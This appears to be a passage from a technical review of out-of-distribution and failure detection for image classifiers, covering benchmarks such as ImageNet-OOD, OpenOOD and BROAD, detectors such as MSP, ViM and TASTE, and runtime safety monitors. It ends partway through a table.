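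Yang and colleagues first removed the thousand known classes from the candidates, together with every concept above or below them in the WordNet tree. They removed "frozen dessert", for example, because its pictures may show ice cream, which is a known class. They also removed the branch under "organism", where WordNet mixes biological and everyday categories and doesn't place "herbivore" above "cattle", although pictures of herbivores include cattle. This left 5,074 candidates. Checking every candidate against every known class would have taken more than five million comparisons, so they compared each candidate only with known classes that share its parent in the tree, such as a coffee maker with a microwave, which left 13,831 pairs. Choosing classes by eye took 20 hours, and a final review of the images took another six.

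The finished dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes, from fried eggs to capacitors. The published class list keeps a few people and plants, such as nurses and pumpkins, but no animals, so ImageNet-OOD can't show how a detector handles an unknown animal species.

### When is a class new?

Much of this work went into deciding what counts as a new class. An earlier dataset, ImageNet-O, lists "pastry dough" as one, but ImageNet-1K already has a class called "dough", which includes pastry dough. A detector that correctly accepts the picture is therefore scored as wrong. Anyone who reads the list carefully can correct this kind of mistake.

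Violins and violas are a harder case, because they are different instruments. A viola is larger, but this is difficult to see unless the two are side by side. ImageNet-1K has a violin class, and human labellers confuse the two instruments, so some images in that class probably show violas. A viola is OOD by its label, but its picture may be indistinguishable from an in-distribution one, as with the trousers that looked like a 1. "Aqualung" and "scuba diver" are hard to separate because nearly every photograph of the breathing apparatus shows a diver wearing it, so both labels are correct.

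Suppose a classifier is trained only to tell dogs from vehicles. A cat is then an OOD input, because it belongs to neither class. But a network can tell dogs from vehicles by learning to tell animals from vehicles, and for that network a cat is just an unusual member of an existing class, much like a dog in a new style. The training data fits both readings equally well. Adding a cat class to the training set would settle the question, so whether a change is semantic can depend on which other classes the classifier had to tell apart.

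Yang and colleagues call this a "semantically-grounded covariate shift" and tried to exclude it. They found the common ancestor of each pair of known classes and widened every known class to the concept just below such an ancestor. "Dog" would widen to something like "animal", which would rule out cats as a new class. This makes the dataset cleaner, but a deployed classifier will still receive images of cats and violas.

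### Matched distances, a zoomed ostrich and untrained networks

Yang and colleagues could now compare new classes in the old style with old classes in new styles. The images in new styles came from ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

To match the size of the two changes, they measured how far each image lay from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-1K, using embeddings from a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. They divided each dataset into 100 subsets of images at similar distances and computed each subset's AUROC against ordinary ImageNet photographs, counting rejection as the right answer for both datasets. The detectors were MSP, energy, and the more recent ReAct and ViM. ReAct caps unusually high values in the embedding before computing the energy. ViM combines the logits with a measure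 of how far an embedding departs from the directions in which training embeddings mostly vary.

At similar distances, the newer detectors caught renditions more easily than new classes. Yang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each set of points,

$$\text{AUROC} = \beta \cdot \text{distance} + \alpha$$

and compared the constants α. For energy, the 95% confidence interval was 85.0 to 87.4 for ImageNet-R and 75.5 to 77.9 for ImageNet-OOD. The intervals were also separate for ViM and ReAct, but they overlapped for MSP. Comparing constants is a slightly odd choice, because α is the height of the line at zero distance, where there may be no images, and lines with different slopes can be far apart there and close elsewhere. The plotted subsets show the same order, however, so the conclusion doesn't rest on α alone.

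Yang and colleagues illustrate this sensitivity with a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier recognised the bird with nearly 100% confidence, and MSP and three newer detectors (Energy, ViM and ReAct) all gave the picture a better score than 99% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD. When the researchers zoomed in on the bird, the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence, and MSP ranked it above 95.3% of the new-class images. Energy ranked it above only 83.7%, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%. To keep accepting the zoomed-in picture, an operator using ViM would have to accept about 38% of the new-class images, compared with about 5% using MSP. One chosen picture is little evidence about the average, but it shows that a detector's score can drop a long way while the classifier's answer stays the same.

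Yang and colleagues also ran detectors on five networks with random weights. They argue that a sound detector should score about 50% on every dataset in this test, because an untrained network has learned nothing about any distribution. The detectors did score about 50% on ImageNet-OOD. But they reliably flagged heavily blurred photographs as abnormal and rated heavily noisy ones as more normal than the originals. They also tended to rate the renditions in ImageNet-R as normal. Random filters still react to contrast between neighbouring pixels. Blur removes this contrast and noise adds it, which is probably enough to change the scores.

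The check establishes that a detector can respond to blur even if the network has learned nothing about what the photographs show, but not how much of a trained network's response to blur has the same origin. It is less decisive for a detector such as ViM, which stores information about the embeddings of the training images and can compare an input with that information even if the network is untrained. The pattern recurred in two other network designs, except with ViM in one of them.

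### Scores below 50%

The largest experiment tested nine detectors on 13 networks, all trained on ImageNet-1K. A new-class detector should accept deviated images, so Yang and colleagues measured how well each detector ranked three sets of them above the new classes of ImageNet-OOD. The three sets were ImageNet-C (photographs with artificial blur, noise and other corruptions), ImageNet-R and a set of sketches. They also ran two tests with ordinary photographs as the images to accept. One took its new classes from ImageNet-OOD, and the other took them from OpenImage-O, whose pictures come from a different collection.

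| Detector | Corrupted vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs ImageNet-OOD | Sketches vs ImageNet-OOD | Ordinary vs ImageNet-OOD | Ordinary vs OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 | 79.8 | 84.6 |
| Max-Logit | 52.3 | 40.4 | 41.0 | 80.5 | 87.9 |
| Energy | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 | 79.9 | 87.6 |
| Max-Cosine | 55.4 | 36.3 | 38.0 | 80.7 | 85.8 |
| ASH-B | 51.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 | 79.5 | 90.1 |
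| ViM | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 | 79.8 | 88.9 |
| ReAct | 41.4 | 35.0 | 36.9 | 63.4 | 82.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 | 59.3 | 76.0 |

On OpenImage-O the newer detectors look like real progress. ViM is 4.3 points ahead of MSP, and ASH-B, which simplifies the embedding by discarding most of its weaker values, is 5.5 points ahead. On ImageNet-OOD, where the style stays the same, ViM's lead is zero and ASH-B falls slightly behind. The best result, 80.7 for Max-Cosine, beats MSP by less than one point. Yang and colleagues looked at the pictures on which the detectors disagreed most with MSP, and found that ViM tends to reject images that look like textures, while ASH-B tends to reject images containing text. OpenImage-O has more of the textures that ViM penalises. Part of the apparent skill at spotting new classes was a dislike of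 certain kinds of picture. (MSP was also the best of the nine at failure detection.)

With renditions or sketches as the images to accept, every AUROC is below 50%, which is worse than chance. ViM's 35.9 means that it gives a photograph of a new class a better score than a rendition of a known class about 64 times in 100. Reversing the score would raise 35.9 to 64.1, but it would also lower the 79.8 on ordinary photographs to 20.2. The detector would then usually give new classes better scores than the kind of images the classifier learned from.

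Yang and colleagues set each detector to reject 75% of the new-class images, then counted how many correctly classified images it also rejected. MSP rejected 18% of the correctly classified ordinary photographs, 53.6% of the corrupted ones and 41.9% of the renditions. ViM rejected 22.2%, 85.3% and 68.8%. On corrupted photographs, ViM therefore did worse than rejecting 75% of all images at random, which would discard about 75% of the correctly classified ones.

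MSP does better in this count than its AUROC of 48.0 on ImageNet-R would suggest. The count includes only images the classifier got right, whereas the AUROC also includes renditions it got wrong. MSP tends to give wrong answers low scores, which are mistakes in new-class detection.

### Full-spectrum tests

ImageNet-OOD separates new classes from new styles to study their effects. A deployed system receives a mix of both, and full-spectrum tests imitate this by including both ordinary and deviated images among those a detector should accept. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) proposed these tests in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, with three benchmarks, the simplest of which uses digits.

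A small network is trained on MNIST. The detector should accept 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST test set, 9,298 from USPS, and 26,032 house numbers from SVHN. The nearest OOD images come from notMNIST, which contains letters in various typefaces on a plain background much like MNIST's.

When only MNIST digits count as acceptable, MSP separates them from the letters with an AUROC of 88.8%. With USPS and SVHN added, it scores 32.5%. Energy falls further, from 99.7% to 25.5%. The added digits make up 78% of the group to accept, and AUROC is an average over that group, so we can estimate how they fare on their own. If a is the AUROC for the added digits alone and the network is the same in both tests, then

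$$0.22 \times 88.8 + 0.78 \times a = 32.5$$

and a is about 17%. MSP prefers a typeset letter to a digit from another dataset about five times out of six.

Yang, Zhou and Liu also showed that a detector could pass the older test, which has no deviated digits, without being able to recognise a digit. They built a score from the average and spread of each channel in the network's first layer. These statistics describe the style of an image and contain almost no information about its subject. In the older test, the style score reached 99.8% on notMNIST and 99.9% on pictures of clothing, higher than every established detector they tried.

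Their own detector, SEM, puts the style score to use by subtracting it. They assume that the features of an image split into a semantic part x_s and a style part x_n, and that the two are independent, so that p(x) = p(x_s)p(x_n). Then

$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(x_s) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

where p(x) comes from the last layer of features and p(x_n) from the first. Suppose log p(x) is −10 for an MNIST 7, −30 for a house number and −18 for a letter. The letter then looks more normal than the house number. If log p(x_n) is −4, −26 and −5, the SEM scores are −6, −4 and −13, and a threshold of −10 accepts both numbers and rejects the letter.

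In the full-spectrum digit test, SEM scored 96.7% on notMNIST. In a medical benchmark, the network learns to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source and should also accept X-rays from two others. SEM scored 99.5% at separating these X-rays from CT scans, while MSP scored 11.3%. But on the same benchmark SEM scored 52.5% against the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, so it could barely tell them from chest X-rays. This is because SEM removes the style, which is the most obvious evidence that such a photograph doesn't belong. The independence assumption is also doubtful here, because a class that never occurs in an X-ray must appear in a different style.

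### OpenOOD and the newest results

OpenOOD v1.5 brought full-spectrum tests to ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues added images from three datasets to those a detector should accept. They drew 10,000 images at random from ImageNet-C, across 15 corruptions and five strengths, and used all of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2. ImageNet-V2 is a second set of photographs gathered to resemble the original test images. The OOD datasets are the same as in the standard test, so any fall in AUROC comes from the added images.

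Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list both results for detectors on the OpenOOD leaderboard, and the fall is large. On ImageNet-1K, MSP drops from 80.6% to 66.6%, and SCALE, the strongest of the listed detectors in the full-spectrum test, drops from 88.9% to 76.8%. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, SCALE drops from 89.4% to 65.6%. SCALE multiplies the embedding by a factor that depends on how much of its total comes from the largest values.

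A more recent detector leads to much the same conclusion. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) observe that methods like SCALE depend on how large the values in an embedding are, which varies from network to network. Their method, RAS, keeps only the ranking of the values. It first sorts the values within each of many training images' embeddings and averages them at each rank, which gives a typical smallest value, a typical next-smallest and so on. For a new image, it replaces each value with the typical value of the same rank. If the typical values are 0.5, 1 and 3, an embedding of (0.2, 6, 1) becomes (0.5, 3, 1). The classifier then computes its logits from the altered embedding, and the energy of those logits is the score.

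On the standard ImageNet test, RAS raises the energy score's average AUROC from 84.0% to 86.6%. Guglielmo and Masana report the following figures for some of their 22 detectors in the full-spectrum test.

| Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 56.7 | 64.9 | 76.4 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 67.7 |
| Energy | 52.9 | 60.3 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.2 | 66.7 |
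| RAS | 51.5 | 63.2 | 82.7 | 78.1 | 75.9 | 70.3 |
| GradNorm | 61.3 | 64.1 | 87.6 | 86.0 | 76.9 | 75.2 |
| ASH | 54.7 | 66.4 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 81.5 | 76.3 |

ASH has the best average, almost 9 points above MSP, but nearly all of its lead comes from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. SSB-hard, like ImageNet-OOD, takes its new classes from ImageNet-21K, and both ASH and RAS do worse than MSP on it. The best of the 22 detectors when averaged over SSB-hard and NINCO is GradNorm, which uses the classifier's gradients, and it is less than 2 points ahead of MSP. The gains over MSP are therefore smaller when the new classes have a familiar style, as Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also found, but this is not visible in the average in the last column.

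Some newer methods reduce the confusion between style and class. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a detector that examines the parts of an object and how they fit together, on the reasoning that a sketched dog still has its parts in the right places. In one test, the images to accept were all deviated, and the images to reject were all original ImageNet photographs of new classes. Established detectors scored between 49.8% and 69.0%, and the full component-based method scored about 80%. However, it processes only roughly one image per second, compared with 89 for a simple baseline.

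The tests have also changed. In OpenOOD's version, the images to accept come in new styles but the new classes do not. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that this makes the effects of style and class hard to separate, and offers ImageNet-FS-X, in which known and new classes come in the same styles. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) does something similar with a stream of images in which known and new classes go through the same shifts, such as a change in the weather. On this stream, the detectors that rely on the training distribution fell to an AUROC of about 50%. A fixed drop in every score would not cause this, because a foggy dog would still rank above a foggy fox as often as before. The result suggests that a change of style can weaken any response to class the score had, as well as push familiar images down the ranking.

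### Should a detector accept every deviated image?

Yang, Zhou and Liu defend the full-spectrum rule by arguing that machine learning is meant to produce models that work beyond their training data, so it makes little sense to reward a detector for rejecting images that a good model would handle correctly. Their X-ray benchmark gives the argument some practical weight, because a diagnostic tool that refuses every scan from another hospital's machine is useless in that hospital. The rule also exposes shortcuts. Without deviated images in the group to accept, nobody would have noticed that a score based on style alone can get nearly full marks.

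But many current models often misclassify these images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report that the ImageNet-1K classifier's accuracy falls from 76.2% on ordinary test images to 54.4% on the full-spectrum set, so it misclassifies nearly half of the images that the detector is supposed to accept. The 200-class version's accuracy is only 43.9%.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Imagine a detector that knows exactly when the classifier is right. It gives a high score to every correctly read image, and the same low score to misread images and new classes. It would rank the correctly read 54.4% above every new-class image, and tie on the other 45.6%, where a tie counts as half. Its AUROC in the full-spectrum test would be

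$$0.544 + \frac{0.456}{2} = 0.772$$

or 77.2%, hardly better than SCALE's 76.8%. From a user's point of view this imaginary detector makes no mistakes at all. A full-spectrum score in the seventies can therefore mean that a detector confuses style with class, or that it rejects images which the classifier gets wrong.

A better classifier would bring the two aims closer together. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tried this with COOkeD, which averages the predictions of three classifiers. Two of them use CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. With a large version of CLIP, accuracy on the full-spectrum set rose to 74.3%, but the AUROC was 75.4%, still slightly below that of SCALE with the ordinary classifier. Classifying more of the sketches correctly was evidently not enough to separate their scores from those of new classes.

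Medical imaging has examples that support both sides. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some changes of appearance produce inputs to which a model should not generalise. A scan from a different machine may still be readable, while an artefact may hide what the doctor is looking for, although the list of possible diagnoses is the same in both cases. Researchers have not agreed on where to draw the line between these cases, so the paper states in advance which artefacts the detector should catch. This approach is less elegant than a general rule but probably closer to what a hospital needs.

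*Face4FairShifts* (2025), a benchmark of face images in several visual styles, uses both rules. In one test, a detector should reject faces in a new style, and in another it should accept them, so a detector with one score and one threshold could not do well on both. The benchmark tries general scores such as MSP and energy for finding new styles, and another set of methods for finding new classes across styles.

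## Out-of-model-scope detection: sorting inputs by whether the model is right

A new-class detector should accept every blurred 7, and a detector that judges by appearance should reject every one. Guérin and colleagues argue that neither rule suits a safety monitor, a component that runs alongside a neural network and blocks unsafe outputs before the rest of the system acts on them. In their view an output is unsafe when it is wrong, however familiar the input looks. They call the task of catching wrong outputs out-of-model-scope detection, which is another name for failure detection. Since the scope D_f contains every input that the model f gets right, the perfect monitor is

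$$m_f^*(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \in D_f \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where 1 means "reject".

On this account, researchers took up OOD detection as a stand-in for detecting the inputs a model gets wrong. Networks usually do well on inputs like their training data and worse on others, so errors should be more likely on unfamiliar inputs. A stand-in makes sense when the real goal is hard to measure, but researchers can easily measure this one by running the classifier on labelled test images and counting its mistakes.

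Using out-of-distribution detection as a stand-in for detecting model errors can let through errors on ordinary images and discard right answers. In one of Guérin and colleagues' examples, brightening CIFAR-10 photographs lowered a classifier's accuracy by about 13%, but the classifier still labelled more than 80% of them correctly. A monitor that rejected all these photographs would discard more than four right answers for every wrong one.

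### A perfect OOD detector still misses errors

To measure the harm, Guérin and colleagues used existing classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and SVHN. They paired each dataset with nine sets of shifted images: three with new classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three with adversarial examples. With two network designs, this gave 54 combinations.

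They first simulated a perfect OOD detector, with an AUROC of 100%, by using the known labels to reject every shifted image and accept every ordinary one. They then calculated its recall, the share of the classifier's errors that it caught. On the 18 combinations with new classes, the median recall was below 93%. The errors it missed were all on ordinary test images. Recall was even lower for deviated images and adversarial examples, where the detector also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

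The 7% depends on the mixture of inputs. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of ordinary images and receives 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 images of new classes. It gets 500 of the ordinary images and all of the new ones wrong, and the perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of these 10,500 errors, or 95%. With only 100 images of new classes, the classifier makes 600 errors and the detector catches 100, or 17%. If a system rarely receives images of new classes, even a perfect OOD detector could therefore miss most of its errors.

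Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, and the ranking depended on whether the task was to catch errors or OOD inputs. Outside-the-Box, which records the range of embedding values for each class and rejects anything outside it, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of OOD inputs. ReAct improved MSP and energy more clearly for catching errors than for catching OOD inputs.

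Their remaining experiment built monitors without the training images that the classifier misreads (127 of 50,000 in one case). These outliers stretch the boxes that Outside-the-Box draws. Leaving them out raised its average recall from 0.75 to 0.77, while its average precision, the share of rejected inputs that were errors, stayed at 0.68. The gain was small but consistent enough across the 54 combinations to be statistically significant. There would be no reason to leave these images out when building an OOD detector, because they come from the training distribution.

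### Two blurred 7s

Failure detection splits the deviated category in two, accepting a blurred 7 that the classifier gets right and rejecting an equally blurred 7 that it gets wrong. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, adopt the same rule and show when the older rules agree with it. Rejecting every deviated image, as Hsu and colleagues did with sketches, gives the same result if the classifier gets all of them wrong, and accepting every one, as in full-spectrum tests, does so if it gets all of them right. Neither condition is close to true for an ImageNet classifier that gets 54.4% of the full-spectrum images right.

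The rule also allows a stricter threshold. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 ordinary images correctly, and the 20 it misclassifies have the lowest scores. A threshold that keeps 95% of all ordinary images accepts 95, including 15 errors. Averly and Chao instead set the threshold to keep 95% of the correctly classified images, which accepts 76 images and no errors. This higher threshold also rejects more images of new classes.

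In tests on ImageNet classifiers, no detector was best at catching all three types of input: images of new classes, misclassified deviated images and misclassified ordinary images. MSP often beat newer methods on the two misclassified types. Errors on deviated images were also easier to catch when the classifier was more accurate on those images, so making a classifier more robust seems to help its detector too.

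This sorting is less useful, however, to a system that repairs its inputs, because it groups inputs that can be repaired with those that can't. The misread 7 and the shirt would both be rejected, although InputReflector could often replace the wrong digit with the right one and could do nothing for the shirt. The classifier had misread all of InputReflector's deviated test images, so a perfect failure detector would have rejected every one. The system would then need a further test to decide which rejected images to repair.

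### Why the ranking reverses on ImageNet-OOD

Yang and colleagues also tested their nine detectors as failure detectors. In this test, a detector should still reject every image from ImageNet-OOD, because its class is new, but it should also reject every image of a known class that the model misclassifies. The table gives the AUROC for seven of the detectors, and each column uses a different set of images of known classes.

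| Detector | Ordinary | Corrupted | ImageNet-R | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9 | 80.8 | 76.1 | 76.8 |
| Max-Cosine | 84.8 | 73.5 | 71.5 | 72.6 |
| Max-Logit | 84.1 | 76.9 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| Energy | 83.1 | 75.5 | 66.4 | 70.9 |
| ViM | 82.5 | 70.7 | 67.1 | 64.7 |
| ASH-B | 81.0 | 67.7 | 71.7 | 70.4 |
| ReAct | 65.7 | 60.2 | 47.9 | 55.9 |

MSP has the highest score in every column. On ordinary photographs, it is 2.8 points ahead of Max-Logit, which uses the largest logit as its score. In new-class detection on the same photographs, Max-Logit led 80.5 to 79.8. This seems odd at first, since both tasks require a detector to reject the new classes.

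Yang and colleagues found that the two detectors rank the new classes almost identically, and that MSP is slightly better at ranking correctly classified photographs high. But Max-Logit ranks misclassified photographs of known classes higher than MSP does. This helps in new-class detection, where those photographs should rank high because they still belong to known classes, and hurts in failure detection, where they should rank low.

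Five images are enough to show that the better detector can depend on the task. The model classifies two correctly and misclassifies one, and the other two show new classes. Detector A ranks them, from most to least normal, as correct, correct, new, misclassified, new. Detector B ranks them as correct, misclassified, correct, new, new. In new-class detection, B correctly orders all six pairs of known-class and new-class images and A orders five, giving AUROCs of 100% for B and 83% for A. In failure detection, the misclassified image joins the group to reject, so A scores 100% and B scores 83%.

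Max-Logit probably behaves this way because many errors come from two classes competing. Suppose a clean but awkwardly written 7 produces a logit of 6.1 for "1", 6 for "7" and 0 for each of the other digits. The classifier wrongly answers "1". The largest logit is slightly higher than the 6 of a well-written 7, so Max-Logit does not flag the error. The MSP is only 0.52, compared with 0.93 for the well-written digit, because the two candidates share the probability. MSP is therefore good at detecting close calls between classes, although it misses weak evidence and so lets a shirt through.

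Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, reached a similar result on a wider range of images, including wildlife photographs and tissue samples. No method they tested beat the softmax baselines across corruptions, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes and new classes. Detectors from OOD research did best only when the new classes also came in a very different style. In its usual form, the comparison even put MSP at a disadvantage, because computers normally store the probabilities with 32-bit precision and round many very confident ones to exactly 1, so those can no longer be ranked. For one network on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised MSP's AUROC for catching errors from 85.9% to 94.9%.

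### A boundary that moves with the model

An obvious objection to the rule is that retraining the classifier changes which inputs a monitor should reject. A test set of failures therefore has to be rebuilt for each network, unlike a test set of new classes, which can be reused for years. This adds less work than it might seem, because most monitors use the network's logits or embeddings and need refitting after retraining anyway. But detectors are harder to compare when one of them changes the classifier, for instance by using a different training loss.

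Suppose five images have scores in descending order. Classifier A misreads only the third, while classifier B misreads the third and the fifth. B is plainly worse, but the AUROC for catching errors is 83% for B and 50% for A, because B's extra mistake is easy to detect. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. It is the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. For A, accepting one to five images in turn gives

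$$\frac{1}{5}\left(0 + 0 + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{5}\right) = 0.157$$

For B, the last error rate is 2/5 instead of 1/5, and the AURC is 0.197. The better classifier now has the better score.

AUROC and AURC ranked two methods differently on CIFAR-100. ConfidNet, which learns to predict the probability of the true class, had the higher AUROC for catching errors on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The other method, a version of MSP that averages over 50 randomly thinned copies of the network, made the classifier more accurate. Its AURC on CIFAR-100 was 0.067, against 0.073 for ConfidNet, so it would let fewer errors through overall.

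A correct answer may also be luck. If some 7s are so blurred that the classifier guesses among ten digits, it gets about one in ten right, and failure detection counts those as images to accept. No detector can tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so the lucky ones should lower every detector's score by a similar amount and seldom change the ranking. A monitor that estimates the chance of a correct answer would sensibly reject all the blurred images, and its score would drop slightly because a few were classified correctly. Guérin and colleagues mention a definition that avoids the problem by calling a set of images OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. Luck averages out over a set, but this definition doesn't apply to single images.

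Correctness is also the wrong criterion for some users. Yang and colleagues point out that systems that keep learning need to find new classes so that somebody can collect examples of them. Rejected images are less useful for this when they mix new animals with dogs the model misclassified.

### TASTE: does the shift affect the model?

Failure detection specifies which inputs to reject, but a monitor has to recognise them without knowing the true answer. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, approach this by measuring whether a shift runs in a direction to which the model responds. Let f(x) be one output of the model, such as the probability of its top class, and let p be the density of the training inputs. The method computes

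$$\mathcal{L}_p f(x) = \Delta f(x) + \nabla \log p(x) \cdot \nabla f(x)$$

which mathematicians call a Stein operator. The gradient ∇f(x) gives the effect on the output of a small change in each input coordinate. The vector ∇log p(x) points towards inputs that are more typical of the training data. Their product is large if moving the input in that direction would change the output a lot. The remaining term, Δf(x), is the sum of the second derivatives of f, a measure of curvature.

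These terms balance so that the average over the training distribution is zero. With a single input coordinate, the operator is

$$\mathcal{L}_p f = f'' + \frac{p'}{p} f' = \frac{(p f')'}{p}$$

Averaging means multiplying by p and integrating, which cancels the p in the denominator:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\mathcal{L}_p f] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} (p f')' \, dx = \big[\, p f' \,\big]_{-\infty}^{\infty} = 0$$

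The integral of a derivative depends only on the function's values at the two ends, and p f′ vanishes there as long as p shrinks faster than f′ grows. The proof for many coordinates is similar, with the surface of an ever larger sphere in place of the two ends.

If the inputs come from another distribution q, the average becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\mathcal{L}_p f] = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\nabla f \cdot \nabla \log \frac{q}{p}\right]$$

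The vector ∇log(q/p) points towards inputs that have become more common relative to the training data. If it is perpendicular to ∇f everywhere, their dot product is zero, however large the shift.

Take the model f(x) = x₁ − x₂, with two independent standard normal inputs for training. Its gradient is (1, −1), its curvature is zero, and ∇log p(x) is (−x₁, −x₂), so

$$\mathcal{L}_p f(x) = -x_1 + x_2$$

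This averages zero on the training data. If every input shifts by (2, 2), the average is still −2 + 2 = 0. If every input shifts by (1, −1), it becomes −1 − 1 = −2. The first shift is twice as long and lowers the average log-density by 4, while the second lowers it by 1. A density detector would therefore react more strongly to the first shift, which leaves x₁ − x₂ unchanged, than to the second, which raises it by 2.

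The example also shows two limits. First, the average is zero only over the whole distribution, and individual values vary. About one training input in six gives a value at least as far from zero as −2, so a value of −2 is weak evidence about a single input. Second, a change in the output is not necessarily an error. If the task is to compute x₁ − x₂, this model is still exactly right after either shift. Kozyra and Reinert trained a small network on the same task with the sign reversed and shifted the inputs by a distance of 10 in various directions. In their experiment, however, the error and the size of the TASTE signal peaked together, presumably because the network had to produce values outside the range it had learned.

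An experiment with MNIST digits comes closer to ordinary use. Moving a digit around a large blank frame left the classifier's accuracy and the average TASTE value almost unchanged. When the digit was rotated, the average TASTE value rose as accuracy fell. Density scores did not distinguish moved digits from rotated ones.

### Results for corrupted, perturbed and adversarial images

For photographs, p is unknown, so Kozyra and Reinert estimate ∇log p with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. They then subtract the average value on training images to correct part of the error in this estimate. The table gives the AUROC for separating shifted images from ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. The corruptions include noise, fog and compression. The perturbations also include geometric changes such as rotation and shear.

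| Detector | Corruptions | Perturbations | Adversarial | Unrelated datasets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.2 | 59.8 | 35.8 | 80.3 | 57.5 |
| Energy | 62.6 | 61.1 | 35.5 | 85.2 | 58.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.8 | 56.2 | 58.2 | 81.9 | 60.6 |
| TASTE | 61.9 | 59.5 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 63.0 |

TASTE has the best overall figure, but its lead comes from adversarial examples. MSP is worse than chance on these, because many attacks make the classifier more confident in a wrong answer than it is on clean images. TASTE's advantage depends on the strength of the attack. Against one strong version of PGD, an attack that alters an image in many small steps, TASTE scored 86.1% and MSP 6.0%. Against a weak version, TASTE scored 43.3% and MSP 58.4%.

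When Kozyra and Reinert dropped the model's gradient and used only the size of ∇log p, the overall AUROC fell from 63.0% to 57.8%. Dropping only the curvature term lowered it by less than a point, so most of the method's performance on CIFAR-10 comes from combining the two gradients. On ImageNet, an extended version that combines the responses of 100 classes reached 79.9% overall, compared with 76.1% for Mahalanobis. ViM was clearly better on unrelated datasets, with 94.3% against about 85%.

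These tests treat every corrupted image as one the detector should reject, even if the classifier labels it correctly. A detector that ignored harmless corruptions, as TASTE is meant to do, would therefore score lower. This makes the MNIST experiment better evidence for the idea than the benchmark figures, although it only measures averages over whole test sets.

An unrelated input can also pass because the model is insensitive to it. In the two-coordinate example, the point (100, 100) is very far from the training data but gives a value of exactly zero. A similar problem occurs when a classifier is very confident. With two classes, the gradient of the top probability f contains the factor f(1 − f), which is 0.24 at a probability of 0.6 and about 0.01 at 0.99. A shirt that the classifier confidently labels an 8 may therefore produce almost no signal. The shirt still counts as an error under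 the definition of model scope, so the fault is in the detection method rather than the definition. The natural remedy is a second monitor that checks whether inputs resemble the training data.

### What a monitor in use has to do

Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, recommend combining monitors for this kind of reason. Their survey covers monitors that leave the network unchanged, so developers don't have to retrain it and it keeps its safety certification. Input monitors catch obvious anomalies but are less reliable for subtler ones, such as rare environmental conditions. Monitors of internal values give more insight into errors but often need a lot of computing power. Output monitors are simple, but networks can be wrong with high confidence in unfamiliar situations. One system for recognising traffic signs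 feeds several monitors into an additional model that predicts when an error is likely. The survey treats monitoring as a complement to testing before deployment, and lists errors on ordinary inputs as a safety concern alongside OOD inputs and attacks.

A monitor also needs a threshold, which its developers must choose without seeing the shifts that will occur in use. In *SENA*, Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues therefore required every monitor they tested to judge one image at a time, with a threshold chosen from the training data alone. Their own monitor stores typical embeddings of correctly classified training images for each class. It measures the distances from these embeddings to one another and to the embeddings of misclassified images, and sets a threshold where the two ranges of distances overlap. It rejects the classifier's answer for a new image if the average distance from the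 image's embedding to the stored embeddings of the predicted class is above that threshold.

Ferreira and colleagues scored the verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for random guessing. In 16 tests with new classes, SENA and Outside-the-Box tied for the best average rank among five monitors, and MSP came last. When the training data was SVHN and the new classes came from CIFAR-10, SENA scored 0.85 and MSP scored 0.29.

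This result is consistent with MSP's success at failure detection on ImageNet-OOD, which was measured by AUROC. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it requires no threshold. A classifier is right about nearly all its training images, and usually very confident, so those images probably give little guidance on where to set a threshold for MSP.

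## BROAD: one set of detectors tested on five kinds of shift

The developers of a monitor rarely know whether it will face blur, new classes or deliberate attacks, but researchers design most detectors with new classes in mind. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) built the BROAD benchmark in *Expecting The Unexpected* to test these detectors on other shifts. They took ImageNet-1K as the training distribution and assembled twelve datasets in five groups. They ran 17 existing scores on two classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. They left out detectors trained on example outliers, because such training can make a detector specialise in those outliers.

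### Where the five groups belong

| Group | Datasets | Correct label | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|
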